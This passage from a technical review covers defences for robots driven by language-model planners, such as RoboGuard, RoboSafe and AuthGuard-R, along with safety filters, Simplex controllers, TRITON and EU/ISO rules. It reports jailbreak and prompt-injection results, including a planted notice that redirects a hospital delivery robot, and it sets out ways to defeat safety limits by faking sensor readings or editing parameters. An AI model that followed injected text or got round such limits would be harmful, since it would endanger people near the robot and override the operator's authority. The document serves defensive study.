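where ∧ means "and". It converts the formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The Corridor C condition needs only two states, "no violation" and "violation". Going to Corridor C moves the automaton into "violation", and nothing moves it back. RoboGuard steps through the planner's actions one at a time and accepts the plan if the automaton ends in an acceptable state. No language model takes part in this step, so the same plan and conditions always give the same answer.

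If the plan fails the check, RoboGuard is supposed to keep as much of it as safety allows, but the published algorithm returns either the whole plan or only the safety conditions. A robot could satisfy those conditions by standing still with P1 on board, so the planner has to produce another plan before the medicine moves.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies φ_safe, the safety conditions the model wrote, whatever the planner proposed. The proof doesn't establish that the model wrote the right conditions. If the model overlooks the spill, a plan that drives through it can still satisfy φ_safe and pass the check.

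### How well RoboGuard worked

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful task, including blocking an emergency exit, colliding with a person and secretly watching someone. They worded each task in ten ways and tried it in three simulated settings, for a total of 210 trials per attack. The planner, based on GPT-4o, refused nearly all the plainly worded harmful requests. When RoboPAIR, the program that had defeated other robots' planners, rewrote the requests, the planner complied with 92.3% of them. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all the harmless tasks.

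An attacker who could also see RoboGuard's map and conditions, and revise the request accordingly, succeeded 5.2% of the time. These attacks succeeded because conditions were missing or wrong. In some trials, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. In the office setting, RoboPAIR succeeded 4.3% of the time against the full system and 12.8% when the model had to write its conditions without first reasoning in writing.

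On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none of the 35 with it, though zero out of 35 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. In one trial, the attacker told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard wrote a new condition and stopped the robot from approaching. RoboGuard therefore can't write a condition for a hazard until the robot has mapped it.

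### RoboSafe's checks on each action

RoboGuard examines a plan before the robot starts, but whether an action is safe can depend on details that only become visible later. For example, a robot can safely turn on a microwave that contains soup, but not one that contains a fork. *RoboSafe* (December 2025) presents a guard that checks each action just before the robot performs it.

RoboSafe uses a vision-language model to describe the visible objects and retrieve similar cases from a memory of earlier situations. The model then writes short tests, such as checking whether the robot is holding a knife, and a Python program runs them. If a test detects a hazard, RoboSafe blocks the action. Other tests check what the robot has already done. They can require one action before another, such as taking a fork out of the microwave before turning it on, or a follow-up within a set number of steps, such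 as turning off a stove. When the robot breaks one of these requirements, RoboSafe inserts the missing action before the original plan continues.

The developers tested RoboSafe in a simulated home with three planning programs, all based on GPT-4o. The tasks came from SafeAgentBench, a collection of safe and unsafe household instructions. A refusal counted only if the guard gave the correct reason. The table averages the results over the three planning programs:

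| Guard | Unsafe tasks refused for the right reason | Unsafe tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33% | 84.11% | 96.22% |
| AgentSpec | 25.33% | 66.22% | 91.22% |
| GuardAgent | 33.00% | 54.22% | 53.89% |
| ThinkSafe | 86.67% | 7.56% | 24.11% |
| RoboSafe | 89.89% | 4.78% | 89.00% |

GuardAgent was designed for software agents that use computers or answer healthcare queries. The developers gave it eight examples from SafeAgentBench, the same number they used to start RoboSafe's memory, but it had no robot-specific way of reasoning about a scene. GuardAgent's 33.00% result therefore reflects how poorly one general guard transferred to household robots. ThinkSafe, which was built for robots, refused almost as many unsafe tasks as RoboSafe but also prevented most harmless ones, whereas RoboSafe reduced completion of harmless tasks by 7.22 percentage points.

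Tasks with requirements spread over several steps were much harder. Without a guard, the planning programs produced a safe plan for 10% of them. RoboSafe raised this to 36.67%, so nearly two thirds still failed. In two demonstrations on a real robot arm, RoboSafe stopped the arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden cube onto a figure of a person lying down.

### An independent comparison

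A guard's developers choose the tasks, planner and rival guards for their tests, so their results may overstate how well the guard works. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six guards on the same planners, using 300 unsafe and 300 safe instructions from SafeAgentBench and five methods of disguising the unsafe ones. A harmful outcome means the simulated robot caused the damage the attacker wanted.

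| Guard | How it decides | Harmful outcomes with GPT-4o | Harmful outcomes with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Safe instructions blocked with DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.74% | 41.91% | – |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 35.55% | 31.56% | 3.68% |
| RoboGuard | Model turns rules into conditions | 23.85% | 23.70% | 3.34% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Trained classifier reads the instruction | 20.10% | 17.69% | 2.68% |
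| MADRA | Several language models debate | 13.41% | 24.60% | 5.67% |
| RoboSafe | Model writes tests for each action | 5.75% | 15.07% | 74.92% |

RoboGuard only halved the harm with GPT-4o, far less than the drop from 92.3% to 2.3% in tests by its developers, Ravichandran and colleagues. The tasks may explain part of the difference. The developers tested a robot that drives around and inspects things, while these tasks involved fires, electric shocks and poisoning in a home. Rules written for one robot may not produce useful conditions for another.

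RoboSafe allowed the least harm but would be nearly useless in practice. With GPT-4o, it intervened in 92.76% of attacks but also blocked 91.00% of safe instructions, so it barely distinguished between the two. The robot completed 11.33% of its safe tasks, compared with 64.77% without a guard. Blocking 91% of instructions at random would cut harmful outcomes from 47.74% to about 4.3%, slightly below RoboSafe's 5.75%.

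This contradicts the 89.00% that RoboSafe reports for safe tasks from the same benchmark. RoboSafe's planning programs chose actions step by step, whereas Wang and colleagues had the model write the whole sequence in advance, which might explain some of the gap. A hospital would need to test a guard with its own planner and deliveries before relying on either figure.

The reported delays for RoboSafe also conflict. Its developers report that checking and acting take 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds without a guard, while Wang and colleagues measured 22.81 seconds of checking per task. The developers' figure probably leaves out part of the work, because a call to a large vision-language model normally takes much longer than the 0.02-second difference. RoboGuard took 7.59 seconds per task, and Llama Guard 3 Vision took well under one second.

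Giving a guard more information didn't always help. When Llama Guard 3 Vision checked finished plans with GPT-4o, adding a picture from the robot's camera raised the rate of harmful outcomes from 21.18% to 34.11%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary objects in the picture made the instruction look safer. In a hospital, the picture could also contain the planted notice.

The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists PROTEA, which has a separate language model judge the plan, and SafeGate, which uses a logic solver to check the plan against a contract for the task. According to Chepuri and Srivastava, SafeGate's contracts include conditions under which the robot must abort.

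Safety checks of this kind would probably allow the drive to Station 103. To stop it, a checker needs a record of the pharmacist's order that a notice can't change.

### What the pharmacist signs

AuthGuard-R keeps this record in a signed mission. The table shows its fields with example values for the hospital's delivery, some of them invented:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Mission identifier and version | Delivery 4471, version 1 |
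| Robot | Delivery robot 2 |
| Issuer | The pharmacist |
| Description in words | "Take P1 to Station 101 before 14:30" |
| Permitted actions | Drive, pick up, release |
| Permitted objects | P1 |
| Permitted regions | Pharmacy Desk A, public corridor, Station 101 |
| Numerical limits | Maximum speed for this job |
| Conditions on the robot's state | Release P1 only at Station 101 |
| Expiry | 14:30 |
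| One-time number | A fresh random number |
| Approval policy | One operator for ordinary steps, two for restricted rooms |

The pharmacist can type or say what she wants, and a program called the mission compiler fills in the structured fields. The compiler may use a language model to suggest values, but a conventional program checks the format and the pharmacist confirms the result on a screen. If she requests a delivery to "the office" and the hospital has several, the compiler must prompt her to choose one. It keeps her original sentence for reference, but the robot's permissions come only from the structured fields.

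Her device then computes the signature

σ = Sign(H(tag ‖ Encode(M))),

where M is the mission and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Encode turns the mission into a fixed sequence of bytes, and H is a hash function that reduces the sequence to a short digest. The tag marks the digest as a robot mission, so nobody can pass off a signature made for another purpose as approval for a delivery. Besides authenticating the order, the signature fixes the limits of the whole job.

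The hospital can give each type of action a risk score that determines how many signed approvals it needs. Low-risk actions need one, medium-risk actions need two, and the riskiest need a set number from a larger group of supervisors. Each approval applies to a particular action in one version of the mission, so permission to enter one restricted room doesn't cover any others. The software assigns each action to a standard type before scoring it, so the planner can't lower the score by describing the action in milder words.

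### Labels for where information came from

The planner still needs to read signs and hear speech, so AuthGuard-R tags each piece of information with a provenance label. The label records how the information reached the robot, not whether it is true. Chepuri and Srivastava use eight labels: operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieved document, memory and model.

Each mission field has a list of labels, and only input with one of those labels may change it. Normally, only an authenticated operator or supervisor can change the destination, the package or the permission to record. A trusted sensor can update the robot's current position or report an obstacle. Text from the camera and the planner's own output cannot change any field.

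This is more precise than giving everything the planner reads a single trust score. One request to the model might contain the pharmacist's mission, a sentence from the notice and a suggestion from the robot's memory. The planner can use all three, but the checker treats only the mission as a source of permission.

Labelling the planner's output correctly may be difficult in a working robot. A language model combines everything in its input, so when it outputs "Station 103", the software can't always determine whether the words came from the notice, the memory or the model's own mistake. In Chepuri and Srivastava's experiments, the test program assigned the labels and had a record of where it had placed the false text. For this delivery, a wrong label wouldn't matter much because Station 103 isn't among the permitted regions. It would matter if the pharmacist had signed for either station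 and reserved the choice for a nurse.

### Following the notice through the checks

Planners describe actions in different formats, such as program code or ordinary sentences. A program called the normaliser converts each action into a standard form that gives its type, object, starting place, destination, settings, tool and provenance. If a protected field is missing or ambiguous, the robot doesn't perform the action. AuthGuard-R then makes these checks in order:

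1. The operator's certificate is valid.
2. The signature matches the mission.
3. The mission has the right format and hasn't expired.
4. Nobody has cancelled the mission, and the robot hasn't already completed it.
5. The mission names this robot.
6. The mission permits this action, given the robot's state and the time.
7. The action has every approval it needs.

At 14:10, the robot's camera captures the notice and the planner proposes driving P1 to Station 103. The certificate and signature are valid, and the mission names the right robot, is still active and doesn't expire until 14:30. The sixth check fails because the pharmacist didn't authorise Station 103. If the action carries the camera label, its origin is another reason to reject it. AuthGuard-R records the reason and blocks the action, even if the planner gives a convincing explanation for the new destination.

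An action that passes all seven authorisation checks still has to pass a separate safety check. Chepuri and Srivastava put authorisation first so that the robot doesn't spend time analysing the safety of a drive it isn't allowed to make. The order doesn't affect the outcome, since the robot acts only if the action passes both stages.

The robot now asks the pharmacist what to do, and she phones Station 101. Suppose a burst pipe really has closed it. She changes the destination to Station 103, checks the new mission on her screen and signs it as version 2. This version permits Station 103 and the route to it, and the robot's register marks version 1 as superseded. When the planner proposes the same drive again, AuthGuard-R accepts it because the pharmacist signed the new mission, not because the notice was accurate. If the notice had been false, she would have left version 1 in force and the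 robot would have continued to Station 101, a few minutes late.

AuthGuard-R also keeps a log in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. An attacker could still replace the entire log, so the hospital has to store the latest hash somewhere else from time to time. With the log intact, staff could see that the planner proposed Station 103 after reading a notice and that the pharmacist approved it four minutes later.

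### Results from 240 attacks

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested 11 unauthorised actions that they had written by hand to pass a basic safety check. The safety check alone accepted all 11. With AuthGuard-R added, the system rejected all 11 and still accepted seven legitimate actions. This confirms that safety checks can let unauthorised actions through, but it doesn't show how often a real planner would propose such actions, because the researchers chose these ones to pass the check.

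They then attacked two language-model planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, with false text that claimed to come from a camera, a voice transcript or a printed note. Each planner faced six kinds of attack. In one series, the researchers used prepared text and made it more forceful over at most three rounds. In the other, a second copy of the model rewrote the text after seeing the planner's reply. The table gives the number of trials out of ten in which the planner proposed an unauthorised action:

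| What the attacker tried to change | Claude, prepared text | Claude, rewritten text | Qwen, prepared text | Qwen, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, such as the destination | 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| The object | 10 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| The apparent source of an order | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| The area the robot may enter | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| A setting, such as speed or force | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
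| The tools the robot may use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 11 | 12 | 50 | 36 |

The planners followed the injected change in 109 of the 240 trials, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 unauthorised actions. In the other 131 trials, the planners proposed no unauthorised action for it to reject.

Claude followed a change of goal in only one of 20 trials but accepted a change of object in 17. A hospital that tested only false destinations could conclude that this planner was safe, even though a notice could make it pick up the wrong package. AuthGuard-R would reject both changes because each action is outside the mission.

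AuthGuard-R follows fixed rules, so repeating the same attack gives little new information. If it rejects Station 103 once, it will reject it every time under the same mission. The variety of attacks therefore matters more than their number. Five kinds of attack reached the checker, and the hand-written actions added others, including a replayed mission, a mission meant for another robot and a missing approval.

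Chepuri and Srivastava call these results preliminary. They haven't tested AuthGuard-R in a full simulator or connected it to a robot running ROS 2, where the planner would have to revise its plans as people and obstacles moved. The seven legitimate actions are too few to show how often the checker would interfere with ordinary work. This needs measuring because RoboSafe preserved most harmless tasks in its developers' tests but almost none in Wang and colleagues' test with GPT-4o. AuthGuard-R is less likely than RoboSafe to misjudge a harmless action, because it compares fields instead of relying on a model's judgement, but it will block a sensible detour that the pharmacist forgot to permit.

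### Conditions behind the guarantee

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that

P(bypass) ≤ P(forgery) + P(collision).

The left side is the chance that an attacker gets an unauthorised action accepted. The right side is the chance of forging the operator's signature plus the chance of finding two missions with the same hash, both of which are negligible with modern cryptography. The proof assumes, however, that the software correctly decides whether the mission permits an action. Like RoboGuard's proof, it guarantees that the robot follows the written conditions, but not that those conditions are the right ones.

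An early test showed that the checker can approve a wrong action if the mission is badly written. The robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission left out the battery condition. When Claude proposed returning anyway, AuthGuard-R accepted the action. The researchers added the condition and replayed the action, and AuthGuard-R rejected it. The mission compiler therefore needs as much testing as the checker, particularly if it uses a language model to suggest the fields. The pharmacist's confirmation helps only if she reads the screen, and she may stop reading it after many deliveries in a day.

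A mission can also be correct but too broad. The pharmacist might permit deliveries to every nurse station on the floor to avoid signing a new mission whenever a station closes. The drive to Station 103 would then be permitted, and only the provenance label might stop it. Separate lists of actions and regions can leave similar gaps. If the mission permits releasing P1 and entering the public corridor, it may also permit leaving P1 in the corridor unless another condition requires the release to happen at Station 101. A notice can still influence the route within the permitted regions.

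Narrow missions close these gaps, but the pharmacist has to answer more questions. The hospital could let her approve two corridors in advance while keeping a single destination, since taking the wrong corridor usually does less damage than going to the wrong station.

The checker must also run where an attacker with root access to the planner's computer can't replace it. Even without an attacker, errors in the surrounding software can defeat the check. If the normaliser gives two different commands the same standard form, the checker may approve a harmless action while the motors perform a different one. If the checker crashes, the robot mustn't fall back on the planner's unchecked output. Chepuri and Srivastava keep their checker small and don't use language models in it, which makes it easier to review and to run on separate hardware.

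AuthGuard-R also needs an accurate estimate of the robot's position, because it would approve releasing P1 at Station 103 if the estimate wrongly placed the robot at Station 101. Feng and colleagues warn that attacks on a robot's sensors or position estimate can cause unsafe actions that high-level checks don't detect. A separate safety check might not help, because it may use the same map and position estimate. Ravichandran and colleagues say that a badly corrupted map would make RoboGuard fail.

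The hospital could require evidence from outside the robot's navigation system, such as having a nurse at Station 101 scan P1 before the robot releases it. That would protect the delivery but not the people the robot passes on the way. A speed limit in the motion controller would still give them some protection, because it depends on wheel speed and not on the robot's position on its map.

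## Safety constraints with fixed priority

The hospital robot's speed limit should hold whether a command comes from the pharmacist, a visitor with a borrowed tablet or a planner misled by a notice. Engineers can achieve this by building the limit into the calculation that produces each movement, so that it applies regardless of who sent the command. They can restrict lower-priority movements to ones that don't disturb a higher-priority task, cut any command that exceeds the limit, or let a simple controller take over from a complicated one. None of these methods prevents the robot from driving to Station 103 within the speed limit.

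### Movements that can't disturb a higher-ranked task

Suppose the hospital fits its robot with an arm that slides forwards and backwards. A nurse is taking P1 from the robot's hand, so the top-ranked task is to keep the hand still. At the same time, the robot has a lower-ranked command to drive its base forwards. It can do both if the arm slides backwards as fast as the base moves forwards.

Task-priority control finds such combinations on robots that have more motors than the top task needs. It computes the motor speeds as

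q̇ = J₁⁺ẋ₁ + (I − J₁⁺J₁)q̇₀.

- q̇ is the list of speeds sent to the motors.
- ẋ₁ is the speed that the top task requires, which is zero for the hand.
- J₁ is the Jacobian, a table of numbers that converts motor speeds into the speed of the hand.
- J₁⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J₁. It converts a hand speed back into motor speeds, choosing the smallest ones that work.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of speeds unchanged.
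- q̇₀ is the list of motor speeds that the lower-ranked command asks for.

The part in brackets is the null-space projector. It keeps only the part of any request that lies in the top task's null space, which is the set of motor speeds that leave the hand where it is. *Robotics* papers such as *ToMPC* (2026) compute the pseudo-inverse as J₁ᵀ(J₁J₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

Multiplying the lower-ranked part by J₁ gives its effect on the hand:

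J₁(I − J₁⁺J₁)q̇₀ = (J₁ − J₁J₁⁺J₁)q̇₀ = 0.

The result is zero because J₁J₁⁺J₁ always equals J₁. The request q̇₀ drops out completely, however large it is and whoever sent it.

In the example, the hand's speed is the base's speed plus the arm's speed, so J₁ = [1 1]. If the lower-ranked command is 0.2 metres a second for the base and zero for the arm, the projector changes it to 0.1 forwards for the base and 0.1 backwards for the arm. If a hijacker raises the base command to 2 metres a second, the base moves forwards at 1 and the arm moves backwards at 1, so the hand still doesn't move.

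However, the motors must be able to reach those speeds. If the arm can retract at only 0.5 metres a second while the base drives at 1, the hand moves forwards at 0.5. The controller therefore has to slow the whole lower-ranked movement whenever one motor reaches its limit.

The basic formula gave the base only half the speed it asked for. *Nullspace Structure in Model Predictive Control* (2019) derives a version that also achieves the second task wherever the first one leaves room:

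q̇ = J₁⁺ẋ₁ + (J₂N₁)⁺(ẋ₂ − J₂J₁⁺ẋ₁).

N₁ is the projector, and J₂ and ẋ₂ are the Jacobian and required speed of the second task. The last bracket is the part of that required speed that the first task's movement doesn't provide. The term (J₂N₁)⁺ converts this into movements that leave the hand still. The base now moves at its full 0.2 metres a second, and the arm retracts at the same speed. *Improving Redundancy Availability* (2020) uses an equivalent formula to fit several minor tasks around a main one.

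Each task uses up some of the robot's freedom to move. If a robot has n independent movements, its top task needs m₁ of them and a compatible second task needs m₂, then n − m₁ − m₂ are left. The example robot has two motors and two tasks, so none are left for a third. *Task Hierarchical Control via Null-Space Projection and Path Integral Approach* (2025) notes that any further task then contributes nothing to the robot's movement. An attacker who inserted a false task at the second rank could therefore block every task below it without disturbing the safety task at the top.

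With three or more ranks, a projector must protect every higher task, not just the next one up. According to *Energy-Aware Hierarchical Control of Joint Velocities* (2023), a strict hierarchy includes the Jacobians of all higher tasks when it calculates each lower one. A soft hierarchy permits some conflict between ranks, so a designer who wants a limit to hold against an attacker needs a strict one.

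Most safety limits set a minimum or maximum instead of an exact value. For example, the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person but may stay much further away. *Compliant Hierarchical Control for Arbitrary Equality and Inequality Tasks* (2024) presents a controller that handles both limits and exact targets under strict priorities. Tasks at the same rank can also have different weights, so a designer can balance two non-safety tasks against each other without letting either affect safety.

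The method also doesn't plan ahead. *Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition* (2022) describes it as local, because the controller applies the projection separately in every state and ignores long-term consequences. If the arm has 0.4 metres of travel left and retracts at 0.2 metres a second, it reaches its end stop after two seconds. The base must then stop too, or it will push the hand into the nurse.

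### Cutting a command near a wall

A control barrier function protects a limit by turning it into a number, h, that stays at or above zero as long as the robot is safe. For a robot approaching a wall, h = d − d_min, where d is the distance to the wall and d_min is the closest the robot may come. The rule is that h may not fall faster than a × h, where a sets how sharply the robot slows down as it gets closer. Driving straight at the wall at speed v makes h fall at v, so the rule becomes

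v ≤ a(d − d_min).

With a = 1 per second and d_min = 0.5 metres, a command for 2 metres a second has these results:

| Distance to the wall | Speed limit | Speed sent to the motors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The filter leaves the command unchanged at 3 metres and reduces it at the other distances. In more complicated cases, such as a robot that can also turn, it typically picks the permitted command closest to the one it received. It doesn't use the sender's name or rank, so at 0.7 metres it reduces the command to 0.2 metres a second whether it came from a nurse's joystick, the planner or a forged message.

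A robot that always drives at the limit keeps slowing as it approaches the 0.5-metre line and, in theory, never reaches it. If it starts 1.5 metres from the wall, it is about 0.87 metres away after one second and 0.55 metres after three.

This works only if the robot can brake hard enough. A robot following the limit has to decelerate at a × v. At 2.5 metres per second, that is 2.5 metres per second squared, which is hard braking for a machine carrying medicine. If the brakes can manage only 1 metre per second squared, the robot also needs a top speed of 1 metre per second.

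People are harder for a robot to avoid than walls because they move. If someone 0.7 metres away walks towards the robot at 1 metre a second, the robot's speed limit towards them becomes 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so it must back away at at least 0.8 metres a second. If another person is standing close behind it, no speed satisfies both limits, and the designers have to decide in advance what the robot does. Stopping is the obvious choice, but it breaks the limit for the approaching person, so the guarantee no longer holds.

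### A false distance

If an attacker makes the sensor report 3 metres when the wall is 0.7 metres away, the filter applies its rule correctly to the false reading. It calculates a limit of 2.5 metres a second and passes the command for 2 metres a second unchanged. The correct limit is 0.2 metres a second. The robot crosses the 0.5-metre line after 0.1 seconds and would hit the wall after 0.35 seconds.

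Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how controllable a robot is partly by how often it satisfies its control barrier functions. If that score is calculated from the robot's own sensor readings and those readings are wrong, the robot could score 100% and still hit a wall. The test therefore needs a separate measurement of the robot's position.

One defence is to fit two independent distance sensors and use the shorter reading. If the sensors read 3 and 0.7 metres, the limit stays at 0.2 metres a second, and the robot doesn't have to work out which sensor is wrong. An attacker who controls one sensor can still make the robot drive too slowly, but not too fast. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) reports tests in which a drone with a more general filter stayed out of unsafe regions while one of its two sets of sensors was under attack. That result doesn't cover an attacker who can deceive both sets.

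Capping the robot's wheel speed at 0.5 metres a second would increase the time it takes to reach the wall from 0.35 to 1.4 seconds and reduce the energy of the impact to one sixteenth.

### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture switches between controllers, whereas a filter adjusts commands. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the architecture's three parts as a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment and to update software while a machine was running. They now use it with learning-based controllers, which are difficult to verify.

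On the hospital robot, the untrusted part could be the language-model planner together with the navigation software. The safe controller might only be able to brake in a straight line and stand still. It couldn't deliver P1, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to maintain or recover safety, so it can be simple enough to verify. The untrusted part is more capable, but it can move the robot only while the monitor allows it.

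The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent an accident. For a robot driving towards a wall, the latest safe distance is

d_switch = d_min + vT + v²/(2b),

where T is the delay before the brakes act and b is how hard they slow the robot. The middle term is the distance the robot covers during the delay, and the last term is its braking distance. Suppose d_min is 0.5 metres, the delay is 0.2 seconds and the brakes manage 0.5 metres per second squared:

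| Speed | Distance covered during the delay | Braking distance | Latest distance for the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.20 m | 1.00 m | 1.70 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.25 m | 0.85 m |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.04 m | 0.04 m | 0.58 m |

These figures assume that the untrusted controller doesn't make the robot speed up during the delay. A hijacked controller might, so the designers should use the highest speed the robot could reach before the brakes act.

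If the monitor switches too early, the robot keeps stopping in narrow corridors and frustrates staff. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller sends limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary switches. The paper's own design lets the two sides cooperate on perception. Such links need care on a robot that outsiders may attack, because the safe side could accept false information from the untrusted side.

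Letting three copies of the planner vote would be a poor substitute. Copies protect against a broken circuit board, but they share any fault in their software. All three would read the same notice about Station 103 and probably make the same mistake. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear plants, where software faults common to every copy are the main concern and the established defence is to use different designs. Simplex follows this principle, because a braking routine has almost nothing in common with a language model.

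*GURU* also traces the design's spread from Lui Sha's 2001 work to flight control and spacecraft, where engineers call it runtime assurance. A well-known related system is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness in a tight turn. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Lockheed Martin, one of the developers, credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

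That record is good evidence that a simple controller can take over from a much more capable one in time, but not that it can do so under attack, since nobody was tampering with the map or the aircraft's position estimate. If a Simplex monitor on the hospital robot used the same false distance as the planner, it would not switch controllers. RoboGuard has the same weakness if its map is wrong.

### Who can change the limits

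Engineers often describe limits like these as fixed, but a limit in software is fixed only for people who can't edit it. The table shows some ways an attacker could defeat the wall filter when the robot is 0.7 metres from the wall and receives a command for 2 metres a second:

| What the attacker changes | Limit the filter applies | Speed sent to the motors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
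| The distance reading, to 3 m | 2.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
| a, from 1 to 10 per second | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| d_min, from 0.5 m to 0 | 0.7 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| The route, by sending speeds straight to the motors | None | 2 m/s |

The change to *a* adds only one digit to a settings file. The filter keeps running and could still report that it is enforcing its limit.

The other two methods have similar weak points. In task-priority control, someone could swap two ranks or alter the robot's description of its own arm. Suppose the altered description has the arm moving only half as far as it really does. When the base drives forwards at 0.2 metres a second, the controller tries to retract the arm at the same speed to keep the hand still. The arm actually retracts at 0.4 metres a second, so the hand jerks backwards at 0.2 metres a second, even though the projection still gives a calculated hand speed of zero.

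In the Simplex example, an attacker could change the stored braking strength from 0.5 to 5 metres per second squared. At 1 metre a second, the monitor would then not trigger braking until the robot was 0.8 metres from the wall. The robot actually needs 1.2 metres to stop, including the delay, so it would hit the wall at about 0.6 metres a second.

Some controllers also change their task priorities deliberately while the robot is moving. *Energy-Aware Hierarchical Control of Joint Velocities* refers to methods that do this without jolting the joints. This is useful when a robot switches jobs, but any program that can request a change can also demote a safety task, so such programs should not be able to alter the top priorities.

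### The TRITON attack

In 2017 attackers put malware, later named TRITON, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such a plant has ordinary controllers that run the process and a separate safety system that shuts it down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. The safety system outranks the ordinary controllers, much as the hospital robot's speed limit outranks its planner. It is the last automatic protection against an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

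The attackers reached a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers, and could then change what the controllers did. The controllers had a physical key switch meant to prevent reprogramming during normal operation, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The attackers also used a flaw in the controllers' firmware, their built-in software.

The attackers' software triggered a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down, as it should when it detects a problem with itself. There was no explosion, but US prosecutors said in 2022 that the attack had caused two emergency shutdowns. Without the fault, the attackers might have kept their access and been able to stop the safety system from responding to a real emergency.

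TRITON attacked the top-ranked component through the route engineers used for maintenance. The plant already had separate safety hardware and a key switch, so the attack also shows how such defences fail.

**Separate hardware** could enforce the hospital robot's speed limit. A small safety controller with its own sensors and memory would sit between the main computer and the motors, so root access to the planner's computer wouldn't be enough to change the limit. The plant's safety controllers were also separate devices, but the attackers could reach them over a network, so the robot's safety controller shouldn't have a permanent connection to the Wi-Fi or to a maintenance computer.

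**A physical key switch** requires someone to be at the robot to change a limit. The switch should block changes electrically. If the controller's software enforces the block instead, an attacker who controls that software can bypass it. The robot should also sound an alarm or be unable to drive while the key is in the programming position, so that nobody leaves it there for months.

Signed firmware lets the safety controller reject software that the manufacturer didn't sign. The signature has to cover the settings as well, because genuine software with a = 10 is as dangerous as forged software. The controller should also reject old versions with known flaws, even though their signatures are valid. Signing doesn't prevent an attack through a flaw in the running software, so the code still needs to be small and carefully tested.

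**No write access from the planner** means the planner can request a speed and read the current limit but has no command for changing it. This protects against mistakes, prompt injection and stolen passwords. In Sun and Zhang's simulations, coding agents could copy a false joint limit from an email into a robot's settings. They couldn't have done so if the settings had been on a device that accepted only movement commands.

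These protections make legitimate changes slower. If the hospital has 20 robots and wants a lower speed limit on a new children's ward, an engineer may have to visit each robot with a key. The hospital could avoid this by letting the planner lower the limit but never raise it above a fixed maximum. Attackers could still slow the robots down, but staff would no longer be tempted to leave the key turned.

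### ISO 10218:2025

In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization added cybersecurity requirements to new editions of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers robot applications and the work areas built around them. The new requirements apply only to security problems that affect the robot's safety. Manufacturers and installers now have to consider whether an outsider could disable a speed limit, as well as whether the limit could fail by accident.

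Feng and colleagues place the standard in a tradition of preventing harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. Engineers often assume that random failures will seldom disable two independent protections at the same moment, but an attacker with access to both can switch them off together.

Contracts and regulators may refer to the standard, but it isn't a law. It covers industrial robots, not service robots such as the hospital's. A hospital could still use its approach when writing a purchasing specification.

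### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines machinery broadly enough to include a delivery robot, but it excludes some products, such as machines specially designed for military or police use. Its definition of a safety component includes software, so a speed filter sold separately could count as one.

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III covers "protection against corruption", where "corruption" means tampering. *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, by IBF Solutions, a consultancy that sells compliance software, explains that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a dangerous situation. The machine must also collect evidence of any interference with its software or settings, whether or not the interference is lawful. The Spanish trade publication Interempresas adds that machines will have to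 identify the software they need to operate safely.

This record would help the hospital discover that someone had changed a from 1 to 10, but it wouldn't prevent the change. It should include authorised changes because a technician's mistake can look the same as an attack through the technician's account.

Under the Regulation's separate rules for mobile machines, a remotely controlled machine must respond only to signals from the intended control units. The unauthenticated links described earlier would probably fail this requirement. An autonomous mobile machine must carry out its safety functions itself, even when a remote supervisor orders an action. This comes close to giving safety constraints a fixed priority in law, because the supervisor's order can't replace the machine's own protection.

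The supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state. They must be able to see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices must be working. An attacker who took over this function alone shouldn't be able to redirect P1 to Station 103. The pharmacy would presumably send its delivery orders through another channel, which needs its own checks.

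The Regulation sets these aims without prescribing technical details such as which sensor to use or how to sign firmware. An autonomous machine must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment requires it.

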